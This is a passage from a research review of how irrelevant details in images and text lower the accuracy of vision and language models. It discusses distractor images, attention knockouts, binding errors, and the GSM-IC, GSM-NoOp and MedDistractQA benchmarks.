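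The losses on renditions are about twice those on photographs, which suggests the simpler explanation that CLIP had seen many drawings and the students had seen very few. Zhang and colleagues considered this and rejected it, citing an earlier study in which CLIP stayed robust after researchers removed the training images most similar to the tests. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as that study, found that the reduced training set still contained at least 11 million renditions.

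A CLIP model trained on 57 million natural images alone scored 17.8% on renditions, compared with 40.8% for a version in which renditions replaced 13 million of the natural images. The two scored about the same on natural images, at 39.7% and 39.0%. So a large part of CLIP's skill with drawings came from training on drawings.

Training a student to copy its teacher only on photographs does little to determine how it will handle a sketch. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that infinitely many rules fit the same limited range of training data and diverge outside it. That could explain much of the students' shortfall without any contamination. It could even explain some of the loss on photographs, since CLIP's training photographs were far more varied than ImageNet's. The distillation experiment shows that a good target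 is not sufficient, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism in the theorem.

### Red pixels and selective neurons

A more direct test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. Zhang and colleagues padded the images with brick-red pixels uncorrelated with the labels, then shrank the padded images to the original size. They trained one 32-layer network on the padded images and another on the originals, and visualised the features in a late layer of each. The features of the network trained on padded images contained much more red.

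This shows that a useless colour can get into the features of a deep network. The experiment compared pictures of features and didn't compare accuracy on images with different padding, so we can't conclude that the colour changed any predictions.

The same researchers checked whether neurons in deep networks fire selectively, as the theory requires. After training, a typical neuron responded strongly to a few classes and barely to most others. But in the later layers of one network, and throughout another, firing rates already differed between classes before training. So selective firing in a deep network, unlike in the two-layer case, does not always come from training.

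### Does training keep or discard the background?

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They prove that, for a network trained on a single domain such as X-rays, the ideal compressed representation contains no information about features that mark the domain but don't help to tell the classes apart. A network with that representation might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores colour. If networks discarded everything that didn't help them tell classes apart, irrelevant detail would do no harm.

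Their evidence comes from testing whether networks can detect images from outside a given domain. With the threshold set to accept 95% of genuine medical images, a network trained on medical images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits. A general-purpose network wrongly accepted only 0.9% of outside images on average across the tests. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that the loss is gradual. As its researchers trained a broad network further on one domain, the network's representations used fewer and fewer independent directions.

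The proof, however, assumes that training compresses the input as far as possible, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may not happen in practice. Also, a feature can affect the output later even if the output carries no information about it during training. In the linear illustration, the output carries no information about an absent feature because that feature is constant throughout training. Its weight may still be 0.1, so the output will change as soon as the feature appears. Similarly, a network can be bad at recognising that an image is foreign even when the foreign parts change its answer.

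Some other training does seem to strengthen background information. *MER-DG* (2026) compares two ways of training encoders, which are networks that turn raw input into features, on several kinds of input from kitchen recordings. The encoders were trained either separately or together. Training them together made it easier to tell from the features which of three groups of recordings an example came from, even though the features used fewer independent directions overall. The paper doesn't establish that this information was unrelated to the labels, so some of it may be ordinary spurious correlation.

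A network can keep background information without harm if it stores it separately. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training the classifiers only on the first three styles. A CLIP network of similar size got 85.7% on the sketches, against 76.5% for the ordinary network. Yet a linear classifier also identified an image's style more accurately from CLIP's features, with an error of 0.19% against 1.02%. The researchers conjecture that broad training keeps uncorrelated features but represents them in separate directions, which a later layer can ignore. As in the distillation experiment, CLIP's advantage on sketches is limited as evidence because its training data already contained so many of them.

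## Vision-language models shown extra objects and images

A network can ignore background information only if it can tell what counts as background. In a vision-language model, a written question can indicate which parts of the picture are relevant. An image network turns the picture into a sequence of visual tokens, and a language model processes these together with the question's tokens and writes an answer. Unlike an object detector, which has to report every object it can find, a vision-language model only has to answer the question, so in principle it could ignore anything in the picture that is irrelevant to the question.

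### Five extra images

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, tested this with whole images as distractors. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five public benchmarks, each question about a single image, and added one, two, three or five other images in random order. The questions concern sizes, positions, distances and counts, and their wording stayed the same however many images there were. For four of the benchmarks, the researchers discarded any distractor that could support an answer by itself. They used the scene descriptions that come with computer-drawn images or, failing that, a vision-language model's judgement. If the check worked, a question about a beer bottle never came with a photograph of a different beer bottle. (The fifth benchmark, MIMIC, supplied its own distractors.)

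The test covered three open models: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision, each with seven or eight billion weights. Their average accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points with one distractor and by 13.3 with five. These figures average over every rotation of the answer options, so that the right answer appears once in each position. A stricter score, circular accuracy, counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every rotation. On questions about size, five distractors cut Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy from 87.7% to 67.7%, and its circular accuracy from 70.7% to 36.4%.

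Using the wrong image is a large part of the problem for LLaVA-OneVision. Given six images, it identified the one a question was about only 26% to 34% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Qwen2.5-VL identified the right image at least 81% of the time on every benchmark, but its average accuracy still fell by 13.1 points. Naming the right image in the prompt and instructing the model to ignore the others recovered only 2.3 of those points, or 18%. Removing the other images restored accuracy completely because the model then received the original input again.

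The 18% is an average of two opposite results. On the two benchmarks where distractors lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy most, naming the image recovered at least half of the loss. Accuracy on size questions, for instance, rose from 67.7% to 79.3%. On the other three benchmarks, naming the image lowered accuracy by another 3.5 to 4.3 points. The prompt that named the image also gave different instructions about the answer format, and on one benchmark it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points with only one distractor present, so the prompt itself probably caused some errors. Uncertainty about which image to use may therefore explain more than 18% of the loss. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Qwen2.5-VL identified the right image for 99.4% of the size questions, and naming that image still left 8.4 points of the loss.

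### Black images

Six images produce about six times as many visual tokens as one, so the extra length might explain the loss. To test this, Huynh and colleagues replaced each distractor with a solid black image of the same dimensions. One black image lowered the score by 0.9 points, and five lowered it by 3.2. The content of the real distractors therefore accounts for about 10 of the 13.3 points lost, or roughly three quarters. This share varied a lot between tasks. For Qwen2.5-VL, black images caused 1.7 points of the 20-point loss on size questions, but 4.0 points of the 5.2-point loss on MIMIC, a counting task.

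Harm does not seem to simply grow with the strangeness of the input. A photograph surrounded by five black rectangles is presumably stranger than six ordinary photographs, but the black images did only about a quarter as much harm as the extra photographs.

This control rules out the simple version of the distribution-shift explanation, in which any sufficiently unusual addition does harm. It doesn't refute the explanation altogether, because a black rectangle gives the output very little to depend on, whereas a photograph contains many objects and positions that the model has learned to use. A question about one of six unrelated photographs may also be rare in training, if most training examples with several images require more than one of them for the answer. Nobody measured how rare either kind of input was.

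### From the distractors to the question

In these prompts the images come before the question, and the model produces its answer at the last position. Information from a distractor could reach that position directly, through the question tokens, or through the relevant image. Huynh and colleagues compared these routes in Qwen2.5-VL by blocking chosen attention connections and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. Each block, called a knockout, sets a connection's attention score to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

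They applied the knockouts in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28, with five distractors present. The table shows the effect on 2,323 questions that the model got wrong because of the distractors and 4,118 that it still got right.

| Connections blocked | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| From distractors to everything else | 56% | 5% |
| From distractors to the text after the images | 47% | 5% |
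| From distractors to the last position only | 3% | 2% |
| From everything earlier to each image | 10% | 57% |

Blocking the text tokens' attention to the distractors works almost as well as blocking all attention to them, while blocking only the direct path from the distractors to the answer does almost nothing. Measurements of attention fit this pattern. The last position gives over 90% of its attention to text, so it gets most of its information about the images indirectly, through the text. The question's tokens do attend to the images, but with five distractors, only 23% to 39% of that attention went to the relevant image. The distractors seem to alter the model's representation of the question, which then affects the answer.

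The last row of the table shows results for a remedy from earlier research, stopping images from exchanging information. This knockout looks much worse than the others, but it also cuts every image off from all earlier tokens, including the opening instructions, so it may break answers for reasons unrelated to distractors. In the first nine layers, it repaired 29% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for blocking the route to the text, so some harmful mixing between images probably occurs in the early layers.

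Blocking distractors from everything else in all 28 layers corrected 76% of the wrong answers. This prevents the distractors' content from affecting the answer, so the other 24% presumably have another cause, such as the relevant image's new position in a longer prompt.

### Training for consistent answers

A knockout is useful only if someone has already marked the distractors. Huynh and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the same answer with and without them. Each of 12,708 training questions appeared with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 distractors, and training minimised

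L = CE + (λ/4) × sum over N in {1, 2, 4, 8} of KL(p₀ ‖ p_N).

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. The term p_N stands for the model's probabilities for the answer options when there are N distractors, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p₀ ‖ p_N) = sum over y of p₀(y) log[p₀(y) / p_N(y)],

is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The second part of the loss therefore penalises the model whenever its own probabilities violate p(y | x, d) = p(y | x), the equation that defines irrelevant detail. The researchers held p₀ fixed within each step, so that this penalty moved the distracted answer towards the undistracted one and not the reverse. The weight λ = 1 worked best.

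| Circular accuracy | No distractors | Five distractors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.7% | 51.4% | 19.3 |
| Training with distractors, cross-entropy only | 72.0% | 64.1% | 7.9 |
| Training with distractors and the consistency penalty | 74.8% | 67.0% | 7.8 |

With five distractors, accuracy rose by about 16 points, nearly 13 of which came from ordinary training on questions with distractors. The consistency penalty added about 3 points, and about as much without distractors, so on average it made the model more accurate but no more resistant to distraction. Ordinary training cut circular accuracy on MIMIC without distractors from 68.0% to 61.2%, but training with the penalty kept it at 67.9%.

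None of the training questions came from the five benchmarks, and many were about medical images, diagrams or geometry, so the training can't have helped mainly by making the test pictures familiar. It could have helped by making the model familiar with the format, a question about one of several images. That would support a version of the distribution-shift explanation in which the format is unfamiliar, although the training may also have taught a skill that the model would have lacked in any format. The benefit carried over to three and five distractors, numbers that never occurred in training, so it was broader than the benefit the digit networks got from training with flankers.

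### A tyre beside a fish

Random images rarely suggest a particular wrong answer. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Idis to study what happens when added objects suggest one. They started with 4,050 photographs, each with one main object from one of nine categories, such as dog, fish or vehicle, and used an image generator to add one to four objects to each scene. Aligned objects go with the right category, like a dog bowl beside a dog. Conflicting objects go with another of the nine categories, like a birdcage beside a vehicle. Unrelated objects (umbrellas, clocks, televisions and suitcases) go with none of them.

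The researchers tested four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Conflicting objects lowered accuracy most, and adding more of them lowered it further. Accuracy was almost the same with four aligned or unrelated objects as with one. A clock beside an insect is probably about as unusual as a dog bowl beside an insect, but only the dog bowl is associated with another answer on the list. Competition between answers therefore explains the difference better than rarity does. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, the loss of accuracy also depended on what the added objects meant.

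In one photograph, Qwen3-VL correctly identified a ray as a fish. After the generator added a tyre, the model's reasoning described the tyre as "more prominent" and its answer changed to "vehicle". The prompt had asked for the category of the main object, so this is partly a mistake about which object the question referred to, and some people might hesitate too if the tyre were large enough. In a separate test with pasted objects, accuracy fell as the distractor went from small to large, from 96.1% to 94.0% for Qwen3-VL and from 92.9% to 88.3% for a weaker model, R1-OneVision.

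Bae and colleagues also counted the visual attributes that Qwen3-VL mentioned in its reasoning. The model was right more than 97% of the time when fewer than 20% of these attributes belonged to conflicting objects, and almost always wrong when more than half did. This correlation alone doesn't show that the description affects the answer, because a model that is already going to answer "vehicle" will naturally describe the tyre. So the researchers took finished reasoning and blocked attention from the final answer to the words about distractors. Accuracy rose, and it fell when they blocked the words about the main object instead, which shows that the written description does influence the answer. Instructing the model to identify the main object first and use only that object's attributes raised accuracy by just 0.5 to 1.2 points.

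The second half of Idis uses geometry problems. The researchers left each diagram unchanged and added extra figures on a blank strip to its right. For a problem about a circle, the extra figure might be another circle, a quadrilateral, or a table taken from a test of logical reasoning. Unlike extra sentences in the question, the extra figures did not make the models' reasoning longer. The unrelated tables did the most harm, and Bae and colleagues suggest this may be because tables are further from the training distribution.

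That is possible, but tables are common, so the unfamiliar part would have to be the combination of a table and a geometry problem. Unlike a plain circle, a table also contains words and numbers that a model could mistake for data in the problem. Geometry figures with just as many labels would make a better comparison. The first extra figure caused most of the drop in performance, but it also added the blank strip, so the wider picture may have contributed.

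### Irrelevant text and the answer "no"

The irrelevant detail can also be text beside an image. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether a certain object is present, and then added a sentence from Wikipedia that had nothing to do with the image. They measured the model's preference as a margin,

m = log P(yes) − log P(no),

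which is positive when the model prefers "yes". If m₀ is the margin without the added sentence and m_c the margin with it, the two are related approximately by

m_c ≈ a × m₀ + b.

This relation is affine, a straight line with slope a and intercept b. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark about which objects are present, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. Multiplying by a shrinks every margin towards zero, and adding b shifts it towards "no". A margin of 1 becomes −0.5, so a weak "yes" turns into "no", while a margin of 4 becomes 1.15 and the answer stays "yes". The model answers "yes" only if its original margin was above −b/a, or about 1.9, which corresponds to an 87% probability of "yes".

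The line accounted for 90% of the variation in m_c. It also predicts when adding irrelevant detail should change the answer to a question, which is called a prediction flip. Answers flipped on 42.2% of the questions with the smallest original margins and 0.1% of those with the largest. On questions held out from the fitting, under a slightly different prompt, the full formula, which combines a shift with shrinking, explained 92% of the variation, compared with 76% for a shift alone and 64% for shrinking alone. The fit was poorer for some models, and explained only 42% of the variation for Qwen2-VL-7B on one benchmark.

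Wang and colleagues offer a derivation based on the competition for attention. Let Z_O be the sum of exp(score) over the original tokens and Z_C the same sum over the added ones. Softmax then leaves the original tokens with a share

λ = Z_O / (Z_O + Z_C)

of the attention. If the margin depends roughly linearly on what attention collects, then

m_c ≈ λ × m₀ + (1 − λ) × m_C,

where m_C is the margin that the added text would produce alone. This has the right form, with a = λ and b = (1 − λ) × m_C. But it also implies that longer text should make a smaller, by increasing Z_C. In a test that put the text before the question, a was 0.70 for short passages, 0.73 for medium ones and 0.74 for long ones. So the derivation shows how a straight line could arise, but competition for attention is probably not the whole cause.

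Other controls suggest that the model was partly responding to how the prompt presented the text. In the main condition, the sentence came after the question, following the words "The following caption is possibly related to the image:". That prompt flipped 16.5% of answers, and the introductory words flipped 13.5% even with no sentence after them. With the sentence before the question, only 3.7% flipped. (These rates come from the margins. In the answers that the model actually wrote, the main condition flipped only 2.3%, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact rates.)

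At least part of the shift towards "no" comes from the answer words rather than the image. When the researchers changed the answer words from "yes" and "no" to "true" and "false", the shift went the other way, and the share of positive answers rose from 44.1% to 86.6%. Some shift towards "no" might be reasonable, because a caption that may describe the image but doesn't mention a dog is weak evidence that there is no dog. But that evidence should favour "false" just as it favours "no".

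The rarity of a text poorly explains whether it does harm. A sentence with its words shuffled is much less like training text than the original sentence, yet shuffled sentences flipped 3.2% of answers, compared with 3.7% for ordinary text in the same position. Captions for other images did the most harm in these controls, flipping 20.7% of answers when they came after the question, although they are good English and the kind of text one would expect to find beside an image.

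The model's original preference mostly survives. Wang and colleagues reversed the formula, m = (m_c − b) / a, on questions they hadn't used to fit it, and this cut flips on POPE from 16.6% to 6.1%. Irrelevant context also had a much smaller effect in a more realistic test, where four models lost between 0.1 and 1.9 points of accuracy when the added text was a search result.

### Objects that share features

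Several of these results suggest that distractors do more harm when they resemble what the model needs. One theory of why draws on what psychologists call the binding problem. To perceive a red square and a green circle, a visual system must register which colours and shapes are present and also which colour goes with which shape. People who have to judge a scene very quickly sometimes report combinations that aren't there, such as a red circle.

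*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) measures how much opportunity a scene gives for such mistakes by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Four models of the time, including GPT-4o, described scenes of 8 to 15 objects, and their errors increased with both the number of triplets and the number of objects.

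A search task more cleanly separates the effect of distractors' resemblance to the target from the effect of their number. All the models could tell with perfect accuracy whether there was a green circle among 4 to 50 red circles. In a second version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so every distractor shared its colour or shape. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. Both versions use artificial arrangements of coloured shapes, so it is hard to see how unfamiliarity could explain such a difference.

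Campbell and colleagues argue that these mistakes are a side effect of a useful kind of representation. A network could have a separate representation for every combination of colour and shape, in which case a green T would have nothing in common with a green L. Or it could represent "green" and "T" separately and combine them, which they call a compositional code. This code can represent combinations that never occurred in training, but the representations of objects that share features overlap and can interfere with one another. If this is right, the same property that helps a network handle rare combinations also makes it more vulnerable to distractors that look like the target.

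More recent work supports the first part of this argument. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured the similarities between Qwen2.5-VL's representations of 16 coloured letters. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from a compositional code, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if each combination were represented separately. In a search task, the model's attention went mostly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

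Does the image network lose track of which features belong together, or does the language model fail to use that information? Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much of it an image network's representations contain. Let O be the list of colour-and-shape combinations in a picture and Z the network's representation of the picture. The share of the information about O that Z contains is

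I(O; Z) / H(O) = 1 − H(O | Z) / H(O),

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the list before one looks at Z, and H(O | Z) is what remains afterwards. The researchers estimated the second quantity by training small networks, called probes, to read the list from the representation. Each picture contained 18 objects, with six colours and six shapes among them, and H(O) was 39.9 bits.

In DINOv2, a widely used image network, the single token that summarises the whole picture contained 48.5% of this information, while the full set of tokens for different parts of the picture contained 92.2%. Vision-language models usually receive the full set, so many of their binding errors may arise later, when the language model processes it. But as Huang and colleagues point out, a probe can find information that the rest of a model never uses. The share was also lower in harder scenes. In a test with computer-drawn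 solids, it fell from 58.7% to 45.0% when the camera was lowered so that objects hid more of one another. Both figures are adjusted for how well the network had registered the features themselves.

People avoid binding errors by attending to objects one at a time, and a model can learn to do something similar. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL to write down each object's position, shape and colour before answering, and another to answer immediately. After training on searches with a single target, both were almost perfect on new single-target scenes. Only the first remained accurate when there were several targets, even though extra targets ought to make the search easier. The first model's attention had also shifted from the distractors to the target.

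The copy that listed objects also did much better at counting. Both copies trained on scenes of 6 to 10 objects, and on scenes of 11 to 15 the copy that answered immediately fell to 0%. This comparison is less informative because that copy had never seen a correct answer above ten in training. With real photographs, both copies struggled even within the range of counts they had trained on, although the one that listed objects still did better with larger numbers.

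## Mathematics and medical questions with one extra sentence

Irrelevant detail is easier to control in a written problem than in a picture, because a researcher can add one sentence without changing any other word, whereas editing a picture can introduce seams, hidden objects or blank strips. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, did this with school arithmetic, where answers are easy to check. The models they tested are obsolete, but their benchmark, GSM-IC, is still useful because it varies several properties of the added sentence separately.

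### Claire's father and the neighbour's shampoo

One of the problems states that Jessica is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. How old is Jessica now? Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, and Jessica is still 24. (Taken literally, the new sentence means that Claire's father was 14 when she was born, so it's a slightly odd thing to find in a school problem.)

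Shi and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems, and wrote templates for an extra sentence, with blanks for a person and a number. The sentence could be on the problem's topic or off it. For a problem about tickets for fairground rides, an on-topic sentence gives the distance somebody rides to the bus station, and an off-topic one gives somebody's shoe size. The person could be a stranger or someone connected with a character in the problem, such as a neighbour. The number could be within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range. The researchers checked by hand that the sentences didn't change the answers. They produced 58,052 altered problems and tested models on a sample of 4,000.

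The main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002. The prompt included one solved example with its steps written out, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The model solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones.

Part of that drop may come from the choice of problems. The researchers kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and the same prompt solved just 60.3% of a wider sample of GSM8K. The model had presumably got some of the 100 right by luck, and almost any change of wording would have made it get a few of those wrong. Comparisons between kinds of added sentence don't have this weakness, because the researchers added every kind to much the same problems.

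| Property of the added sentence | Accuracy if present | Accuracy if absent |
|---|---|---|
| On the problem's topic | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Person connected with a character | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Number of similar size | 70.2% | 74.6% |

The topic of the added sentence mattered most. Off-topic sentences did much less harm than on-topic ones. If rarity were the cause, they should have done more, because a shoe size is presumably rarer in a problem about fairground tickets than another fact about riding. Resemblance to the problem fits the results better, as it did in the visual searches where distractors shared a colour or shape with the target.

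In one problem, a bar of soap costs Maria $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. An added sentence mentions that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions, the model treated the ten months as the life of the soap and answered $960. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it copied out the sentence about the neighbour but never used the ten, and it answered $96 because it did not divide by two. The $96 is hard to attribute to a misreading of the added sentence, since the calculation uses nothing from it.

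Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Giving it a solved example that contained an irrelevant sentence did nearly as well, at 76.8%. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer worked best, at 88.1%. At least one of the 20 was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the model could solve nearly all of them, but not reliably. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from training on strong distractors.

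Shi and colleagues also report that the model solved only 6% of the 100 problems correctly no matter which sentence was added. This figure is low partly because the sample contained about 40 versions of each problem, and the model had to get all of them right. A model that was right 95% of the time, independently on each version, would get all 40 right for only 13% of problems (0.95⁴⁰).

More examples in the prompt did not make the model more robust. Using four solved examples instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. On altered problems that needed more than two steps, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.8% to 69.4%, and when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, it fell from 76.0% to 70.6%. Shi and colleagues call this overfitting. If the longer prompt contained only problems in which every fact was needed, it may have strengthened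 the model's tendency to treat every fact as needed.

### Five small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) added clauses that look much more relevant to the calculation but require no operation. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. The variant with an added clause in each problem is called GSM-NoOp.

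In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The task is to find his total for the three days. He picks 2 × 44 = 88 on Sunday, and the smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. But Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, both subtracted the five small ones from Sunday's total and answered 44 + 58 + 83 = 185.

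| Accuracy | Original GSM8K | New names and numbers | With the added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 76.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 95.1% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 94.9% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Phi-3-mini's score fell the most, by nearly 66 points from the original problems. Chance can't explain drops of this size. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) re-analysed the published figures and found that all 25 models did significantly worse with the added clauses, but only 3 did when names and numbers changed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, are also sceptical about the effect of changing names and numbers, which was significant for 8 of the 20 models they re-ran. They didn't study the added clauses, so their criticism doesn't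 apply to GSM-NoOp.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason formally. They suggest that training problems contained only the information needed for the answer. A model could do well on such problems by turning every number into an operation, and a phrase like "five of them were smaller" resembles phrases that called for subtraction. On this explanation, the errors come from distribution shift, because a rule that works on the training distribution fails on problems with an irrelevant number.

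Mirzadeh and colleagues ran two further tests, and neither result fits this explanation very well. In one, they replaced the eight solved GSM8K problems in their standard prompt with eight GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the extra clause. The models then had examples of the supposedly unfamiliar situation, but Llama3-8B's accuracy rose only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and Phi-3-medium's fell from 29.4% to 22.6%.

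They also had each model first read eight versions of the problem it was about to see, with different numbers and without the clause. A model that copies solution steps should do very well, since it only has to repeat what it has just read. Two weak models improved greatly, Mistral-7B from 16.2% to 62.5% and Gemma-2B from 4.7% to 48.3%, but Llama3-8B and Phi-3-medium each gained a point or less. Ivanova and colleagues remark that this might mean the models struggle to match patterns, which is nearly the opposite of the original conclusion.

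### Why mention the small kiwis?

Another explanation is that subtracting the five kiwis is sensible. A reader may assume that a stated fact matters, as in the dilution effect. That assumption is safer in school problems than in conversation, since nearly every number in a school problem is used to get the answer. A solver who knows this may guess that the small kiwis aren't supposed to count, perhaps because Oliver threw them away.

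Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of the clauses with numbers in school problems belong in the calculation, so the odds are 19 to 1 that a new one does. But a writer who wanted to leave out the small kiwis would normally say so. If such a writer would use wording this vague only a fiftieth as often as a writer who meant nothing by it, the odds that the clause belongs fall to 19 to 50, which gives a 28% chance that 185 is the intended answer. The solver should still say 190. If that ratio is a tenth, the odds are 19 to 10, and 185 is the better guess.

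If 185 is a reasonable guess, the clause has changed the probabilities of the answers, so it is relevant by definition. The benchmark would then be marking a defensible answer as wrong.

The published examples differ a good deal in this respect. One problem asks how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini counted only the items kept and answered $39. The word "if" ties the donation to the question, and I suspect many people would hesitate over it.

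The problem about Liam's school supplies gives the current prices and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer for what Liam should pay now is 24 × $6.75 + 10 × $11 + $19 = $291. OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is last year's price. No sensible reading of this question gives that answer, so at least some of the failures were plain mistakes.

The reasonable-reading explanation also accounts for one of the odd results above, since someone who has seen a problem eight times without a clause has more reason to think the clause matters when it appears the ninth time. But the explanation doesn't easily account for the result with eight examples whose solutions ignored the clause, because those examples should have shown what the questioner wanted.

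It isn't a complete alternative to distribution shift either. A model presumably expects numbers to matter because they did matter in its training problems, which is close to what Mirzadeh and colleagues propose. The explanations differ over whether the response is a mistake, and over which clauses should do harm. If models are reading reasonably, a clause that plainly changes nothing should be harmless, however unusual it is. (Meaningless text gives a cleaner test, because nobody could read it as relevant.)

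### A re-test with audited clauses

An independent re-test in March 2026 checked this prediction. Most of the researchers behind GSM-NoOp worked at Apple, which had never released the problems, so the re-test used new ones. Guided by the published examples, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 problems, and 945 of the clauses were usable. Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each labelled the clauses as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

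With all 945 clauses, the re-test reproduced the original drop almost exactly. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of them (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Progress in AI can't be why the drop disappeared, because the re-test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had lost about 32 points in the original paper.

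One clause that passed the audit offers a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase. In another, four of the boys in a group are siblings of some of the girls. In one rejected clause, a review had found that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets were two-pointers. That plausibly changes his score, so a model that adjusts for it may well be right and the answer key wrong.

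It is unclear how far this undermines GSM-NoOp, because the new clauses may be worse than the originals. If many of the clauses Opus wrote change the answer, they would cause a large drop for a reason that might not apply to Apple's problems, and the similar size of the two drops would be a coincidence. Nobody can check this without the original data.

Another weakness of the audit is the low agreement between its two auditors. Their kappa score was only 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Opus kept 36% of the clauses and GPT-5.5 kept 12%. If the kappa refers to decisions to keep or discard, they agreed on about 73% of clauses, compared with 61% expected by chance, and Opus kept nearly nine in ten of the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept. That would mean they disagreed mostly about how strict to be. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's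 selection, so the result doesn't depend on using the stricter one.

More seriously, the filter may have kept the easiest clauses. Both auditors were language models, and Opus also wrote the clauses and took the test. The auditors would probably label any clause that confuses models "ambiguous", and removing all such clauses would make the drop in accuracy disappear even if the models had no good reason to be confused. Human judges who labelled the clauses without knowing how models had answered would give better evidence. The sample was also small. With 117 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

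Even so, a 30-point drop on the audited clauses would have been obvious, so much of the apparent harm in this kind of test probably comes from clauses whose relevance is debatable. That explanation fits GSM-IC less well, because a neighbour's shampoo has no plausible bearing on the price of Maria's soap, but the GSM-IC results come from much weaker models.

### A joke about single-stranded DNA

In medicine, the relevance of a detail can be harder to judge, and mistakes matter more. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built the MedDistractQA benchmark by adding a sentence to each question in MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, each with a medical term from one of the wrong options. Some use the term in a joke or metaphor, and others attach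 a medical fact to someone other than the patient, such as a relative or a pet.

In one question, a six-year-old boy has painful urination and red urine, and the options describe viruses that might be responsible. The right answer is a virus with double-stranded DNA. The added sentence says the patient joked that his favourite mystery novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "hint" and chose the virus with single-stranded DNA, despite noting that the virus it identified isn't typically associated with urinary infections.

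| Average loss of accuracy, in points | Jokes and metaphors | Facts about other people |
|---|---|---|
| General open models (18) | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Medical open models (3) | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Commercial models (8) | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Individual models lost between 1.3 and 17.9 points. Those that did better on the original questions generally lost less, and commercial reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most robust. Additional training on medical text made no significant difference overall, and neither did an instruction to ignore irrelevant information.

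The added jokes clearly had no diagnostic value. The added facts about other people are less clear-cut, because a blood relative's illness can be evidence about a patient. However, another question mentions an aunt's friend who carries sweets for low blood sugar, which doesn't help a doctor diagnose the patient.

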